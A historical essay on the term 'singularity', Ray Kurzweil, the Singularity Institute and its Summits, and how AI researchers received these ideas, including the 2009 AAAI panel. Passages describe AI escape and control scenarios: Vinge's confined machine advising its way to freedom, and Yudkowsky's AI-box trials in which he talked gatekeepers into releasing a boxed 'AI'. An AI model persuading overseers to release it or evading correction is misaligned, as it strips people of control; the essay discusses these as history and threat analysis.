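# The singularity label and Ray Kurzweil: what they cost AI safety with machine learning researchers

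## What people meant by "the singularity"

AI risk is the claim that advanced artificial intelligence could cause a catastrophe, including the loss of human control or human extinction. Machine learning researchers build computer systems that learn from data, and their opinion of that claim matters most in practice because they would have to do much of the work of making such systems safe. Much of the early advocacy came from outside their field. Organised concern about AI catastrophe developed alongside transhumanism, a movement to enhance human bodies and minds with technology, whose hopes included radical life extension and mind uploading (copying a mind into a computer). The nonprofit at the centre of that concern was called the Singularity Institute until 2013, when it became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). The most famous person to predict a singularity was the inventor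 Ray Kurzweil, who expected technology to transform human life beyond recognition by 2045.

The word comes from mathematics, where a singularity is a point at which a function stops being well defined, often because its value grows without bound, as 1/x does when x approaches zero. Physicists use it for the centre of a black hole. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge (1993) traced its use for human history to a remark John von Neumann made in the 1950s. Stan Ulam recorded von Neumann as saying that technology was speeding up so much that it seemed to approach "some essential singularity in the history of the race". Vinge added that von Neumann was probably thinking of ordinary progress, not superhuman minds. The word was therefore ambiguous from the start, and people later used it for at least three different claims.

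### Good's explosion and Vinge's horizon

The oldest of the three meanings comes from the British mathematician I. J. Good, who did not use the word "singularity". In 1965 he defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design a better machine than people can, and that machine could design a better one still. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion". He wrote that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided that it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". In the passage that Vinge quotes, Good also thought it more likely than not that somebody would build one within the twentieth century.

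Good's argument depends only on a feedback loop, not on any trend in past progress. Its weak point is the assumption that the loop is strong enough to sustain itself. Even if a machine could improve its successor, each round of improvement might be harder to find than the last, and the process would then fizzle out. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at the Singularity Institute and then MIRI, later restated the idea as a question about the returns on reinvesting intelligence in more intelligence, which he called an open problem. More recently, Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* split the loop into three (better software, better chip designs, more chip factories) and asked which could sustain an explosion without the others.

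Vinge popularized the word, first in a January 1983 opinion piece for *Omni* magazine and then in the 1993 paper, which he presented at a symposium sponsored by NASA's Lewis Research Center. His *Miscellaneous nonfiction, and a bibliography* lists the *Omni* piece as his first on the subject in print. He expected technology to produce greater-than-human intelligence within thirty years, and said he would be surprised if it happened before 2005 or after 2030. He thought it could come from computers that "wake up", from large networks, from close links between people and machines, or from biology. He suspected that amplifying human intelligence would be an easier way to get there than pure AI.

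Vinge added to Good's argument the claim that we cannot predict what follows the arrival of superhuman minds, a point where "our models must be discarded". A novelist who tries to describe the world beyond it runs into an opaque wall, because the characters who matter are smarter than the author. Vinge was also much more pessimistic than Good, and thought physical extinction was one possible outcome and perhaps not the worst. He doubted that anyone could keep such a machine locked up, and asked the reader to imagine being shut in a house by masters who think a million times more slowly. Over some years of your time, you would surely come up with advice for them that happened to set you free. He thought strict built-in rules would not help much either, because they would make the machine less able and competition would favour builders who left them out.

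People who otherwise agreed disputed how much humans could know about what would follow the singularity. Finney, Hanson and colleagues (1998), including Vinge and Yudkowsky, spent two weeks on the Extropians email list, a transhumanist forum, arguing over whether humans could understand posthumans at all.

### Kurzweil's accelerating change

Kurzweil's claim is about the speed of technology in general, and superhuman machines are one of many consequences he drew from it. *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (Kurzweil, 2001) sets out his argument that every evolutionary process speeds up because each generation of tools helps to make the next. Any single method, such as shrinking transistors, follows an S-curve, with a slow start, a steep climb and a plateau. But he argued that another method takes over as each one nears its plateau, and that the chain of S-curves adds up to a continuing exponential.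 He counted Moore's Law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, as the fifth such method in the history of computing. He expected it to end by 2019 and three-dimensional circuits to succeed it.

He backed this with a small model. Let V be the computing power that a fixed sum of money buys, W the world's knowledge of how to build computers, and t time. Then:

V = C₁ · W

W = C₂ · ∫ V dt

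Computing power (V) is proportional to knowledge (W), and knowledge grows at a rate proportional to computing power. W therefore grows at a rate proportional to itself, which is exponential growth. With the constants simplified, V = A · B^(C·t).

His data looked steeper than that. He had plotted speed per $1,000 for 49 calculators and computers from across the twentieth century on a logarithmic scale, where an exponential shows up as a straight line, and the points bent upward. So he let total spending on computing, N, grow exponentially as well:

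N = C₄^(C₅·t)

W = C₂ · ∫ (N · V) dt

The solution is a double exponential, a curve whose growth rate itself grows exponentially. (The essay prints it as V = A · (B^(C·t))^(D·t), which is a slip. Multiply out the exponents and what remains is a term in t², faster than an exponential but a good deal slower than a double one. The appendix to his 2005 book, *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited*, has the right form, with e^(c₄·t) inside a second exponential.) The curve that he fitted to the 49 machines is a true double exponential too:

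calculations per second per $1,000 = 10^(6 × 3.4^((year − 1900)/100) − 11)

This implies that the doubling time falls from about four years in 1900 to a little over one year in 2000. Around 2023 the curve passes 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations per second, Kurzweil's estimate for one human brain (100 billion neurons with 1,000 connections each, each connection making 200 calculations per second). Around 2049 it passes 2 × 10²⁶, his estimate for ten billion brains.

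Most of the conclusion is already built into the second equation. If knowledge instead accumulates at a rate proportional to the square root of computing power, because the easy discoveries come first, the basic model gives quadratic rather than exponential growth. Kurzweil's answer was to cite the historical record. In *Review of Kurzweil, The Singularity Is Near*, a discussion on the web forum LessWrong, one contributor suspected him of cherry-picking from that record and said that plenty of technologies had broken his law. Another replied, reasonably, that the charge is much less useful without specifics.

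Kurzweil acknowledged that hardware alone cannot think. He expected the software to come from reverse engineering the brain, because he believed that the resolution of brain scanning was doubling every year. In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), he therefore expected that by the end of the 2020s computers would pass the Turing test, in which a machine has to be indistinguishable from a person in conversation. The date usually given for this forecast is 2029. In a later, broader version, which *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025) quotes, an AI will by then "do everything that any human being can do".

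The 2045 date rests on a different calculation, which AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near* reconstructs from the book. Kurzweil predicted that in the early 2030s, $1,000 will buy 10¹⁷ calculations per second. The world will spend about $10¹² a year on computing, so each year's new machines will add at least 10²⁶ calculations per second, about the capacity of all living human brains. He placed the singularity later, in the mid-2040s, when $1,000 will buy 10²⁶ calculations per second and a single year's production will equal a billion times all human intelligence. AI Impacts, a project that collects evidence on AI timelines, could find no reason why the threshold should be a billionfold rather than parity. The calculation also compares one year's new hardware with all living brains, which is a minor fault if computers last only a few years. The serious gap, it seems to me, is that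 nothing in the calculation ties the pace of software to the pace of hardware.

Kurzweil was optimistic about the singularity, expecting people to merge with machines, live as long as they liked and remain, in an extended sense, human. He also wrote at length about engineered pathogens and runaway self-replicating nanobots, and he accepted that technologists should give up certain dangerous designs. But in 2001 he concluded that the singularity "is not a grave danger to be avoided" and called it the goal of our civilisation. He remained optimistic in his 2024 sequel, *The Singularity Is Nearer*, where he argues, according to the jacket, that humanity will transform life on Earth "profoundly for the better".

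### Three curves from one starting point

Arguments about the singularity often depend on which of three shapes a curve has. Each curve here starts at x = 1, with k = 0.1 and time in years.

- Exponential: dx/dt = kx. Growth is proportional to size. The solution, x = e^(0.1t), becomes enormous but is finite at every date.
- Hyperbolic: dx/dt = kx². Growth is proportional to the square of size. The solution is x = 1/(1 − 0.1t), which becomes infinite at t = 1/(k·x₀), here year 10.
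- Logistic: dx/dt = kx(1 − x/100). Growth starts out almost exponential and dies away as x nears a ceiling, here 100.

| Year | Exponential | Hyperbolic | Logistic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 1.11 | 1.11 | 1.10 |
| 2 | 1.22 | 1.25 | 1.22 |
| 5 | 1.65 | 2.00 | 1.64 |
| 9 | 2.46 | 10.0 | 2.42 |
| 10 | 2.72 | infinite | 2.67 |
| 50 | 148 | – | 60 |
| 100 | 22,026 | – | 99.6 |

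After one year the hyperbolic, exponential and logistic curves lie within one per cent of each other, too close for noisy data to separate them. The hyperbola is the first to diverge noticeably, because its doubling time keeps halving, from five years to two and a half to one and a quarter. The exponential and the logistic stay within two per cent of each other for the first decade. Extrapolating from the early part of a curve is therefore unreliable, as Yann LeCun, a leading researcher in neural networks, later argued against Kurzweil.

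Only the hyperbola has a singularity in the mathematical sense. In *SIMPLER Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, the roboticist Hans Moravec (2003) was surprised by how little it takes to produce one. If x grows at a rate proportional to a power of x, any exponent above 1 makes x reach infinity at a finite date, though an exponent closer to 1 puts that date further off. If the rate is instead proportional to x times a term in log x, x grows as a double exponential, which is very fast but always finite.

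Kurzweil's own curve is one of those that stay finite. *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited* includes the hyperbolic equation, but he sets it aside there because infinite knowledge is hard to imagine in a world of finite matter and energy. In *Response to 'The Singularity Is Always Near'*, Kurzweil (2006) explained that he meant the word as a comparison with the event horizon of a black hole, which is hard to see past, and not as a point of infinity. Critics have often read him as predicting infinity anyway. *Machines of Loving Grace* derives the name from a rate of progress that shoots off to infinity. In *Appendix L*, an online supplement to a book, Michael Bess took Kurzweil's remark that the world would make twenty years' worth of progress in fourteen years and then again in seven, continued the series with "and so on", and found the result absurd. If each interval were half the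 one before, the intervals would add up to 28 years, and progress would become infinite by then. Under Kurzweil's stated rule, that the rate of progress doubles every decade, the intervals are roughly 12.5, 6.6 and 4.5 years, and their total grows without limit, so his forecast does not reach infinity at any date, though it may be wrong for other reasons.

### Where the claims collide

In *Three Major Singularity Schools*, a post on the Singularity Institute's blog, Yudkowsky (2007) sorted claims about the singularity into three schools, each with a modest core claim and a strong version. The core claims are compatible. The accelerating change school, whose main advocate is Kurzweil, holds that change leads to more change and so speeds up. The event horizon school, associated with Vinge, holds that minds smarter than ours would make the future stranger than most science fiction. The intelligence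 explosion school, associated with Good and Yudkowsky himself, holds that minds that can improve minds create a feedback loop.

The strong versions of the three schools contradict one another. The accelerating change school holds that technology follows curves smooth enough to date the arrival of AI with fair precision. The event horizon school holds that the future after a smarter mind arrives is absolutely unpredictable, because predicting what that mind will do requires being as smart as it is. The intelligence explosion school holds that each improvement in intelligence sets off, on average, more than one further improvement of similar size, like a nuclear chain reaction, and that the path need not be a smooth exponential. Yudkowsky gave the example of a forecaster who extends Moore's Law past the arrival of smarter-than-human AI to make a prediction about 2099. That forecaster predicts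 what the event horizon school calls unpredictable, and assumes a human pace of progress where the intelligence explosion school expects a much faster one.

The strong horizon thesis is also a problem for pessimists, because if nothing can be known about what comes after the singularity, nobody can know that it will be deadly. A weak chess player can predict that a grandmaster will win without predicting the moves, and people who warn about AI risk have to make a similarly limited claim, that the outcome can be foreseen even if the details can't.

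### Why AI risk does not need Kurzweil's curves

The argument for AI risk, which doesn't specify a date or a growth rate, is roughly that people will at some point build machines that outperform them at most intellectual work, including planning and research. The builders may fail to give those machines the goals they intended, or may lose the power to correct them. A machine that is more capable than its overseers and has goals that conflict with theirs could do irreversible harm.

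Let x stand for machine capability and suppose, purely for illustration, that human level is x = 10. The hyperbola reaches it in year 9, the exponential in year 23 and the logistic in year 24. If a critic shows that progress follows an S-curve rather than an exponential, human-level machines arrive one year later in this example, and the problem of control remains. To defeat the argument this way, the critic would have to show that the curve's ceiling lies below human level. Vinge himself described that possibility, in which hardware trends flatten out, nothing ever "wakes up" and the runaway never starts. It is a real objection, but it concerns the limits of machine intelligence and would need its own evidence.

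The shape of the curve affects how bad the risk is. From x = 10 to x = 90, the hyperbola takes about eleven months, the exponential 22 years and the logistic 44. Having decades rather than months to notice a mistake puts people in a far better position, which is why believers in a fast intelligence explosion tend to worry most. But this dispute is about Good's feedback loop, and the price of computing since 1900 does little to settle it.

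### What the claims have in common

Still, a researcher could reasonably take the three for one doctrine. All three involve machines, or machine-enhanced people, that exceed human intelligence, and Vinge and Kurzweil both expected this within a few decades. Vinge based his dates largely on the steady improvement of hardware, the same kind of evidence that Kurzweil used. Kurzweil also adopted Good's loop. His list of the singularity's principles includes machines that rewrite their own designs in an ever faster cycle, which he presented as a prediction of his formula for acceleration. He used passages from Good and Vinge as epigraphs, and his website reprints Vinge's essay under the title *What is the Singularity?*. The quotation from Good ends just before the condition about keeping the machine under control, which is the part that matters most for AI risk.

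Yudkowsky complained about people who mashed the schools together into what he called "Singularity paste". He was more annoyed by a fourth meaning, which he said readers invented after seeing a blog post about a newspaper article. In this version, some crazy nerds think that an unspecified huge nerd thing is about to happen, and it is all "geek religion". A contributor to the LessWrong discussion of Kurzweil's book described a milder version of the same reaction. After finding a Wikipedia article on the singularity full of Kurzweil quotations and exponential graphs, the contributor dismissed the whole group of ideas, but still believed that AI was achievable and would profoundly affect the world.

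## The Singularity Institute and its Summits, 2000 to 2012

The Singularity Institute came out of transhumanist mailing lists. According to Wikipedia's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, Yudkowsky was mostly self-educated and had been involved with the Extropians, the group whose email list hosted the 1998 debate about posthumans. He wrote the first version of his essay "Staring into the Singularity" in 1996, at 17. In March 1999 he started a list for "Singularitarians", people who wanted to make a singularity happen. *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute* dates the first message on another list, SL4, to 6 February 2000.

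SL4 stood for "Shock Level Four", a level in Yudkowsky's ranking of futurist ideas by how much they would shock a newcomer. *SIAI* (2011), a LessWrong reader's study of the institute's tax filings, quotes his warning about getting too far ahead of an audience. He wrote that a gap of one level produces enthusiasm, a gap of three frightens people, and a gap of four "can get you burned at the stake". So he knew from the start that most outsiders would find these ideas hard to take.

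### A plan to build superhuman AI

Yudkowsky (1999), in *The Plan to Singularity*, set out how a small group of enthusiasts could create smarter-than-human intelligence, which is what he meant by the singularity. He posted the plan to the Extropians list and two others on 1 January 2000. Its central idea was a "seed AI", a program that starts out less intelligent than a person but can redesign itself, then use the intelligence it gains to redesign itself again. Yudkowsky was proposing to build the feedback loop that Good had described. He wanted to finish by 2010, and preferably by 2005.

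He was in a hurry to create a superhuman mind before anyone could fight a war with nanotechnology, which he thought was the most likely thing to wipe out the human race. "To win, we need to create an AI," he wrote. He was also ready to oppose any regulation of AI development, or to evade it if it passed.

The plan had a section on publicity. He hoped for rich Singularitarians in Silicon Valley, programmers who believed in seed AI, politicians who stayed out of the way, and "no fad television programs about the Singularity". The audiences he considered winning over or calming down ranged from internet tycoons and readers of *Wired* to truck drivers and televangelists. They did not include academic AI researchers, whose theories he thought were too simple because the field had formed them in an age of small projects and feeble computers.

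On 27 July 2000 Yudkowsky founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence with Brian and Sabine Atkins, two internet entrepreneurs who funded it. Its tax forms gave its purpose as "Create a Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence". Within weeks Yudkowsky declared much of the plan obsolete, because he now believed that a private research team could write the seed AI without an open-source movement or a new industry behind it. When the institute obtained tax-exempt status in 2001, he sent an announcement to a nanotechnology organisation, which published it as *Singularity Institute receives tax-exempt status*. He wrote that the institute's long-term purpose was "to directly implement the Singularity".

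### How the aim changed

Wikipedia's account is roughly right that the institute was founded to accelerate AI and focused on its risks from 2005, but both claims need qualifying.

Worry about dangerous AI started earlier. The founding purpose included the word "Friendly", which meant AI with goals that are good for people. Yudkowsky (2001), in *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, asked whether a superhuman mind would turn out "safe or uncaring, helpful or hostile". In March 2002 he ran a small test of Vinge's point about locked-up machines. He played an AI confined to a box and tried to persuade a volunteer gatekeeper to release him. The gatekeeper did, and so did a second one that July. Two trials prove very little about real machines, but they suggest that the group was interested in more than speed. According to the timeline, Yudkowsky came to believe between 2000 and 2003 that a superintelligence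 would not necessarily follow human morality.

The institute also still wanted to build AI well after 2005. In May 2007 it described its mission as "developing safe, stable, and self-modifying Artificial General Intelligence", meaning AI that can handle the full range of intellectual tasks. That September it made Ben Goertzel, a designer of such systems, its director of research, and in 2008 it helped him found OpenCog, an open-source project to build one. In February 2011, staff told Holden Karnofsky (2011), a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, that their mission was ultimately to get Friendly AI built before the unfriendly kind. They expected the project could one day cost several million dollars a year.

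The Singularity Institute's reason for building AI changed. In 2000 it saw nanotechnology as the threat and AI as the rescue. By August 2011 it saw AI itself as the threat, and its *Strategic Plan* (2011) called the institute the only organisation "dedicated to mitigating catastrophic risks from artificial intelligence". A machine learning researcher who came across the institute in 2001 would have found a handful of people outside the field who proposed to build a superhuman mind themselves. Ten years later it was a charity that warned about such minds, but its name still described the original project, and a researcher could easily have missed the change.

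The institute also kept its transhumanist ties. It sponsored TransVision, the annual meeting of the World Transhumanist Association, in 2004 and 2005. It also gave presentations at a life extension conference in 2005, the year Yudkowsky wrote his chapters for an academic book on global catastrophic risks. In February 2005, the institute moved from Atlanta to the San Francisco Bay Area, closer to the rich sympathisers Yudkowsky had hoped for.

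### The Summits

The most important of these sympathisers was Peter Thiel, a co-founder of PayPal. From December 2005 to February 2006 he led a fundraising drive that matched donations up to $100,000, and he joined the institute's board of advisors a few days before the drive ended. In May 2006 the institute, Thiel and Kurzweil launched the Singularity Summit, a free one-day event at Stanford University. It became a two-day conference by its second year, stayed in the Bay Area until 2008 and then alternated between New York and San Francisco. By 2011 it drew about 1,000 people.

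MIRI's *Singularity Summit* lists 148 talks, panels and introductions over the seven years. The table groups them by subject, based on their titles. The AI risk column counts anything that appears to concern the dangers of AI, how to make AI safe, or what an intelligence explosion would mean for people. The life extension column includes items on regrowing damaged tissue. The last column counts the items in which Kurzweil took part.

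| Year | City | Items | AI risk | Life extension | Kurzweil |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2006 | Stanford | 15 | 3 | 0 | 2 |
| 2007 | San Francisco | 25 | 4 | 0 | 1 |
| 2008 | San Jose | 15 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| 2009 | New York | 31 | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| 2010 | San Francisco | 21 | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| 2011 | New York | 24 | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| 2012 | San Francisco | 17 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Total | | 148 | 13 | 8 | 10 |

About one item in eleven at the institute's conference was on AI risk. Titles are a crude guide, and some of the other speakers surely touched on the subject, but even a dozen more talks would leave the share below a fifth. The share also fell, from seven of 40 items in the first two years to six of 108 in the next five, while the institute was coming to define itself by AI risk.

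Life extension crowded out AI risk only in 2010 and 2011, and most of the programme was about other subjects. The 2009 Summit, the longest, had talks on quantum computing, self-driving cars, copying whole brains into computers, breeding for longevity, the neuroscience of consciousness and technology forecasting, as well as a panel on venture capital. Anna Salamon of the institute also gave a talk there called "Shaping the intelligence explosion". Someone who attended the whole weekend could reasonably have concluded that AI risk was one of many futurist enthusiasms.

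The Summits attracted serious AI researchers. Sebastian Thrun, who worked on driverless cars, spoke at the first one. Peter Norvig, co-author of the field's standard textbook, came in 2007 and 2012, and the roboticist Rodney Brooks in 2007. Jürgen Schmidhuber and Marcus Hutter, who both worked on mathematical theories of intelligent agents, spoke in 2009, and the computational neuroscientist Terry Sejnowski in 2010. David Ferrucci came in 2011, the year Watson, the IBM system whose development he had led, beat human champions at the quiz show *Jeopardy!*. Most of them talked about their own work. Thrun spoke about driverless cars, Schmidhuber about data compression as a source of curiosity, and Norvig, in 2012, about how to handle very large amounts of data. A speaker could discuss any of these subjects without believing in any kind of singularity.

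Other speakers came to disagree with the idea of a singularity, or at least to qualify it. Brooks rejected the idea of a single sudden break in his title, "The Singularity: A Period Not An Event". At the first Summit Douglas Hofstadter, who wrote *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, offered to "muse rationally about the Singularity scenario", and the environmental writer Bill McKibben spoke on "being good enough". The science writer John Horgan debated Kurzweil in 2008, and a year later Kurzweil devoted a talk to his critics. In 2012 the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell spoke on AI and "the barrier of meaning", the gap between processing information and understanding it. Judging by their titles, most of these talks challenged the date, speed or likelihood of a singularity, and so the views of Vinge and Kurzweil, but none challenged the narrower claim that a highly capable machine with the wrong goals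 would be dangerous.

### Kurzweil's place in the institute

Kurzweil helped found the Summit and was the only person on its programme every year, so people who knew the institute through the conference saw him more regularly than anyone else. Yudkowsky appeared in nine programme items to Kurzweil's ten, and in none in 2008 or 2012.

His formal position was much weaker than that suggests. *The Singularity Wars*, a LessWrong post from just after the institute changed its name, describes him as having served on its board "in varying capacities" up to 2010. The post's dates for his service, 2007 to 2010, came from Wikipedia. Luke Muehlhauser, who became the institute's executive director in November 2011, replied in the comments that, judging from the minutes of board meetings, there had been a miscommunication between Kurzweil and Tyler Emerson, the executive director at the time, and Kurzweil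 had not known he was on the board for most of the period. Muehlhauser acknowledged that he had not been there himself, but he had read the minutes, so his account is better evidence than the Wikipedia entry. According to another comment under the post, Kurzweil attended at most one board meeting.

So Kurzweil was nominally a director for about three years, and nothing in these accounts suggests that he set the institute's direction. But outsiders had reason to associate him with it, because the institute was still using his prestige and seeking his audience eleven years after its founding. In its 2011 plan, it listed him first among the prestigious speakers who made the Summit easier to run, gave "creating a positive singularity" as the aim of its public research, and said it intended to keep placing articles on his website, KurzweilAI.net, and with the transhumanist organisation Humanity+.

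### What the Summits brought in

The first Summits lost money. Entry was free until 2008, and the 2007 event cost $101,577, in a year when three donors (Thiel, Brian Cartmell and Robert Zahra) gave a total of $323,000. The conference first produced a surplus in 2010, and staff described it to Karnofsky a few months later as slightly revenue-positive. The Singularity Institute (2011) reported that the 2011 Summit raised over $300,000, of which a third came from Jaan Tallinn, a co-creator of Skype, a third from other donors during the event or soon after it, and a third from tickets. The institute's annual payroll was then about $350,000. The institute did not report the event's cost, so the profit is unclear, and Tallinn, who had already matched gifts to the institute the previous winter, might well have donated anyway.

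Thiel mattered more to the institute than any conference did. He gave $250,000 of the $500,000 to $700,000 it took in over the year before February 2011. His support began before the first Summit, so the Summit can't have caused it, though it may have helped to keep him interested.

It is also hard to credit the Summit with many recruits. The institute said in 2011 that the conference sometimes brought top researchers to its problems, and named three speakers who had gone on to do relevant work: the philosopher David Chalmers, Steve Omohundro, who studied self-improving AI, and the economist James Miller. But blog posts and Yudkowsky's Harry Potter fan fiction seem to have done at least as much for recruitment. Many of the visiting fellows the institute hosted from 2009 had first found it through LessWrong, which Yudkowsky had set up that year and which had over 100,000 visitors a month by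 2011. In *Video Q&A with Singularity Institute Executive Director*, recorded soon after he took over, Muehlhauser credited between a fifth and a quarter of the money from that summer's fundraising drive to the fan fiction, which he had not expected to have much effect.

The Summit's best-known contact is between Thiel and DeepMind, the AI company that Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded in 2010. LittleSis, a database of connections among powerful people, records that Hassabis met Thiel at Yudkowsky's annual conference and secured his backing there. Business Insider, citing *The New York Times*, says they met at a party at Thiel's home. Hassabis had prepared for a year and knew that Thiel loved chess, so he talked about how the best players understand the different strengths of the bishop and the knight, which are nominally equal in value. Thiel agreed to see the three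 founders the next day and later invested about $2.25 million.

The two accounts fit together if the party took place around the Summit. This is plausible because both Hassabis and Legg spoke there in San Francisco in August 2010, Hassabis on combining neuroscience with machine learning and Legg on how to measure intelligence. Thiel was not on the programme that year. Most likely, the founders got into his house through the Summit and made their pitch there, though neither account proves it. Tallinn, who is sometimes named as another original backer, corrected this in a comment on *DeepMind was funded by Jaan Tallinn and Peter Thiel*, writing that his fund joined only the second and third rounds and ended up with about one per cent of the company.

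The institute's conference was run by people who feared badly designed superhuman AI, yet it had probably helped to finance a company that set out to build general AI. The word "singularity" also did not put off every machine learning researcher. Hassabis and Legg were willing to speak at a conference with that name, although they had an unusually good reason to.

### What the Summits cost

Some of the institute's supporters thought that the conference blurred its message. *The Singularity Wars* said that the Summit had always been off-topic for the institute, and that its speakers lent "tacit endorsement" to the institute's seriousness, if not to its views. One commenter, a donor who agreed with the institute about AI, found it bizarre to give stage time to people who disagreed with it, and expected to donate more now that it had given up the Summit.

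Karnofsky thought the endorsement was worth little. In GiveWell's *Singularity Summit* (2010), he wrote that AI carried enormous risks and benefits, that it was a shame so many people laughed off the subject, and that he would attend that year's Summit. He did not think the institute was a good use of a donor's money. Six months after the conference, he told the institute's staff in an interview that many impressive people were loosely connected with them through the Summit, but that few explicitly endorsed their mission or their ability to carry it out. The more famous people who ought to know better, as he put it, mostly seemed to ignore the institute's arguments. In reply, the staff named Thiel, an investor, and Tallinn, a software entrepreneur.

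Karnofsky did not blame this on the word "singularity" or on Kurzweil. He complained that the institute had few achievements that an outsider could check, such as patents, commercial products or publications outside philosophy. Muehlhauser faced a similar question about "perceived and actual lack of rigor" in his video. He had once argued for publishing in mainstream journals, but had since decided that it usually wasn't worth the delays of four months to two years, the dozens of hours spent on revisions, and the reviewers with a "normal aversion to stuff that sounds weird". He estimated that 30 to 40 papers were waiting for someone to write them up. A machine learning researcher who ignored the institute in 2011 could therefore have done so because of its name and associates, which is the label effect, or because it had published very little where machine learning researchers look.

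*SIAI* argued the opposite, that the Summits were reducing the stigma. Favourable coverage in magazines such as *Time* and *Popular Science* would make strange ideas familiar, and experts who wanted to help but feared "social condemnation" would then find it easier to work on them. This is reasonable, since familiarity does sometimes have that effect. But *SIAI* gave no example of an expert whom the coverage had won over, and the coverage could just as well have made the idea familiar as part of Kurzweil's wider set of claims.

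### A second organisation with the same name

In 2008 Kurzweil became the driving force behind a separate organisation, Singularity University, which taught people about new technologies and encouraged them to use these to help humanity. It was not set up to avoid an AI catastrophe, and Yudkowsky called what it did "technoyay". *The Singularity Wars* argued that the two organisations had almost nothing in common except the word. It added that the university had little to do with the singularity even in Kurzweil's sense, because it dealt with the next generation of gadgets and not with the transformation he expected around the 2040s. A commenter disagreed, saying that helping people to ride a wave of accelerating change is exactly what Kurzweil's theory calls for. On either view, the university focused on accelerating change, while the institute worried about an intelligence explosion.

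From 2008, the Bay Area had both a Singularity Institute, which warned about AI, and a Singularity University, which promoted technology. Their names made the difference hard to see, especially since the institute had by then largely dropped "for Artificial Intelligence", the only part of its name that described its work, in everyday use. The institute also owned the Singularity Summit, although the conference's programme was closer in spirit to the university. Kurzweil was involved in all three. Graduates of the university took to saying that they had been "at Singularity". The university bought the Summit in 2012.

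The two organisations never fought over the word. Despite its title, *The Singularity Wars* recalls only confusion among people who were not in the know. But one reader who had followed the subject for years also admitted to never getting the distinctions straight, and thanked the author for the explanation.

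## How AI researchers received singularity talk, 2008 to 2012

In 2008, the year of the third Singularity Summit, the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), the main scientific society for AI researchers in the United States, began its own study of the field's long-term future. Eric Horvitz of Microsoft, then AAAI's president, and Bart Selman of Cornell University chaired the study, called the Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures. The panel is more useful than most other evidence from these years, which records one person's opinion on one occasion. Twenty-five leading researchers took part, and the two chairs published a summary of the group's views.

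### The AAAI panel

AAAI's website lists the members, who included some of the best-known people in machine learning, such as Tom Mitchell, Andrew Ng, Thomas Dietterich and Sebastian Thrun, who had spoken about driverless cars at the first Summit. Kurzweil and Vinge were not members, and neither was anyone from the Singularity Institute.

AAAI asked the panel to review and respond to the concern that people could lose control of intelligent machines. It traced the concern to Good's intelligence explosion, Vinge's singularity, popular films and Isaac Asimov's robot stories, and did not mention Kurzweil.

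After several months of discussion by email and phone, 19 of the members met on 21 and 22 February 2009 at Asilomar, a conference centre on the Californian coast. Molecular biologists had met there in 1975 to discuss recombinant DNA (genetic material spliced together from different sources), and the chairs wanted to recall the biologists' sense of responsibility. But *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures*, the interim report published that August (Horvitz and Selman, 2009), limited the comparison. The biologists had met around the time of a moratorium on their research and urgently needed to respond to a new ability to modify genes. AI had made "relatively graceful, ongoing progress", and AI scientists openly called the pace somewhat disappointing.

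The panel worked in three groups. David Waltz chaired the one on ethics and law. It asked, for example, who is liable when an autonomous system that advises on medical treatment or weapons targeting causes harm that nobody foresaw, and how people would react to machines that simulate feelings. A second group, on shorter-term challenges, wanted more research on privacy, on smooth transitions between automated and human control, and on machines that can explain their reasoning, goals and uncertainties. It also warned that criminals or hostile governments could build malware that learns about its victims, though the chairs knew of no such case yet. Only David McAllester's group, which dealt with the pace of AI and with control, took up the singularity.

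### Kurzweil at one end, the movies at the other

McAllester's group thought that the public, science-fiction writers and futurists focused on radical long-term outcomes and overlooked the ordinary uses and problems of AI. Horvitz and Selman placed these outcomes on a spectrum, with the writings of "Ray Kurzweil and others" on a coming technological singularity at the utopian end and people who feared the "rise of intelligent machines" at the other. They said popular novels and movies had fuelled this fear. They called both perspectives radical and attributed them to futurists and science-fiction authors.

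The chairs named no thinkers at the pessimistic end of this spectrum. Yet Good and Vinge had both written about control, and AAAI had named them in its instructions. Yudkowsky and Steve Omohundro had each published a paper in 2008 on how advanced AI could go wrong. The members may well have read some of this work, since they reviewed earlier writing on the intelligence explosion, but the chairs named none of these writers in their report. Anyone who knew the subject only from that report would have concluded that the worries came from films, while the optimists had a book. This is the best sign of a label effect in the panel's work, though it tells us more about what the members associated AI risk with than about why they doubted it.

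The panel members' doubts went beyond Kurzweil. They were sceptical overall about an intelligence explosion, a "coming singularity" and "the large-scale loss of control of intelligent systems". The panel thought an AI catastrophe was unlikely, and since the chairs listed the three separately, it is hard to attribute that view to confusion between Kurzweil's forecast and everyone else's.

The report contains no probabilities or dates, so it is much less clear how unlikely the panel thought this was, or why. Horvitz and Selman passed on a suggestion that scientists share with the public the rationale for their "overall comfort", but they did not set out that rationale. They came closest when they remarked on the disappointing pace of progress. That would explain the panel's mood without Kurzweil's influence, since people who had spent their careers on stubborn problems had little reason to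 expect a sudden explosion. Slow progress is also a good reason to doubt early dates, but it only postpones the problem of control.

Kurzweil's fame also affected the panel. Some members believed they were meeting amid "a perception of urgency by non-experts", and the chairs cited *The Singularity Is Near*, both the book and the forthcoming film, as an example. McAllester's group proposed to tell people outside the field how unlikely the radical outcomes were, and to turn their attention to "actionable, shorter-term challenges". These researchers saw the singularity partly as a public relations problem. But the publicity probably also helped the people who worried about AI risk, because it gave the profession a reason to discuss loss of control at all.

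The members treated the subject as open. They felt that researchers should find better ways to understand and verify the range of behaviour of complex computer systems, to reduce surprises. Some also wanted a better definition of "intelligence explosion", a classification of its variants, and technical work on how likely and how risky each one would be. The Singularity Institute could have endorsed both requests.

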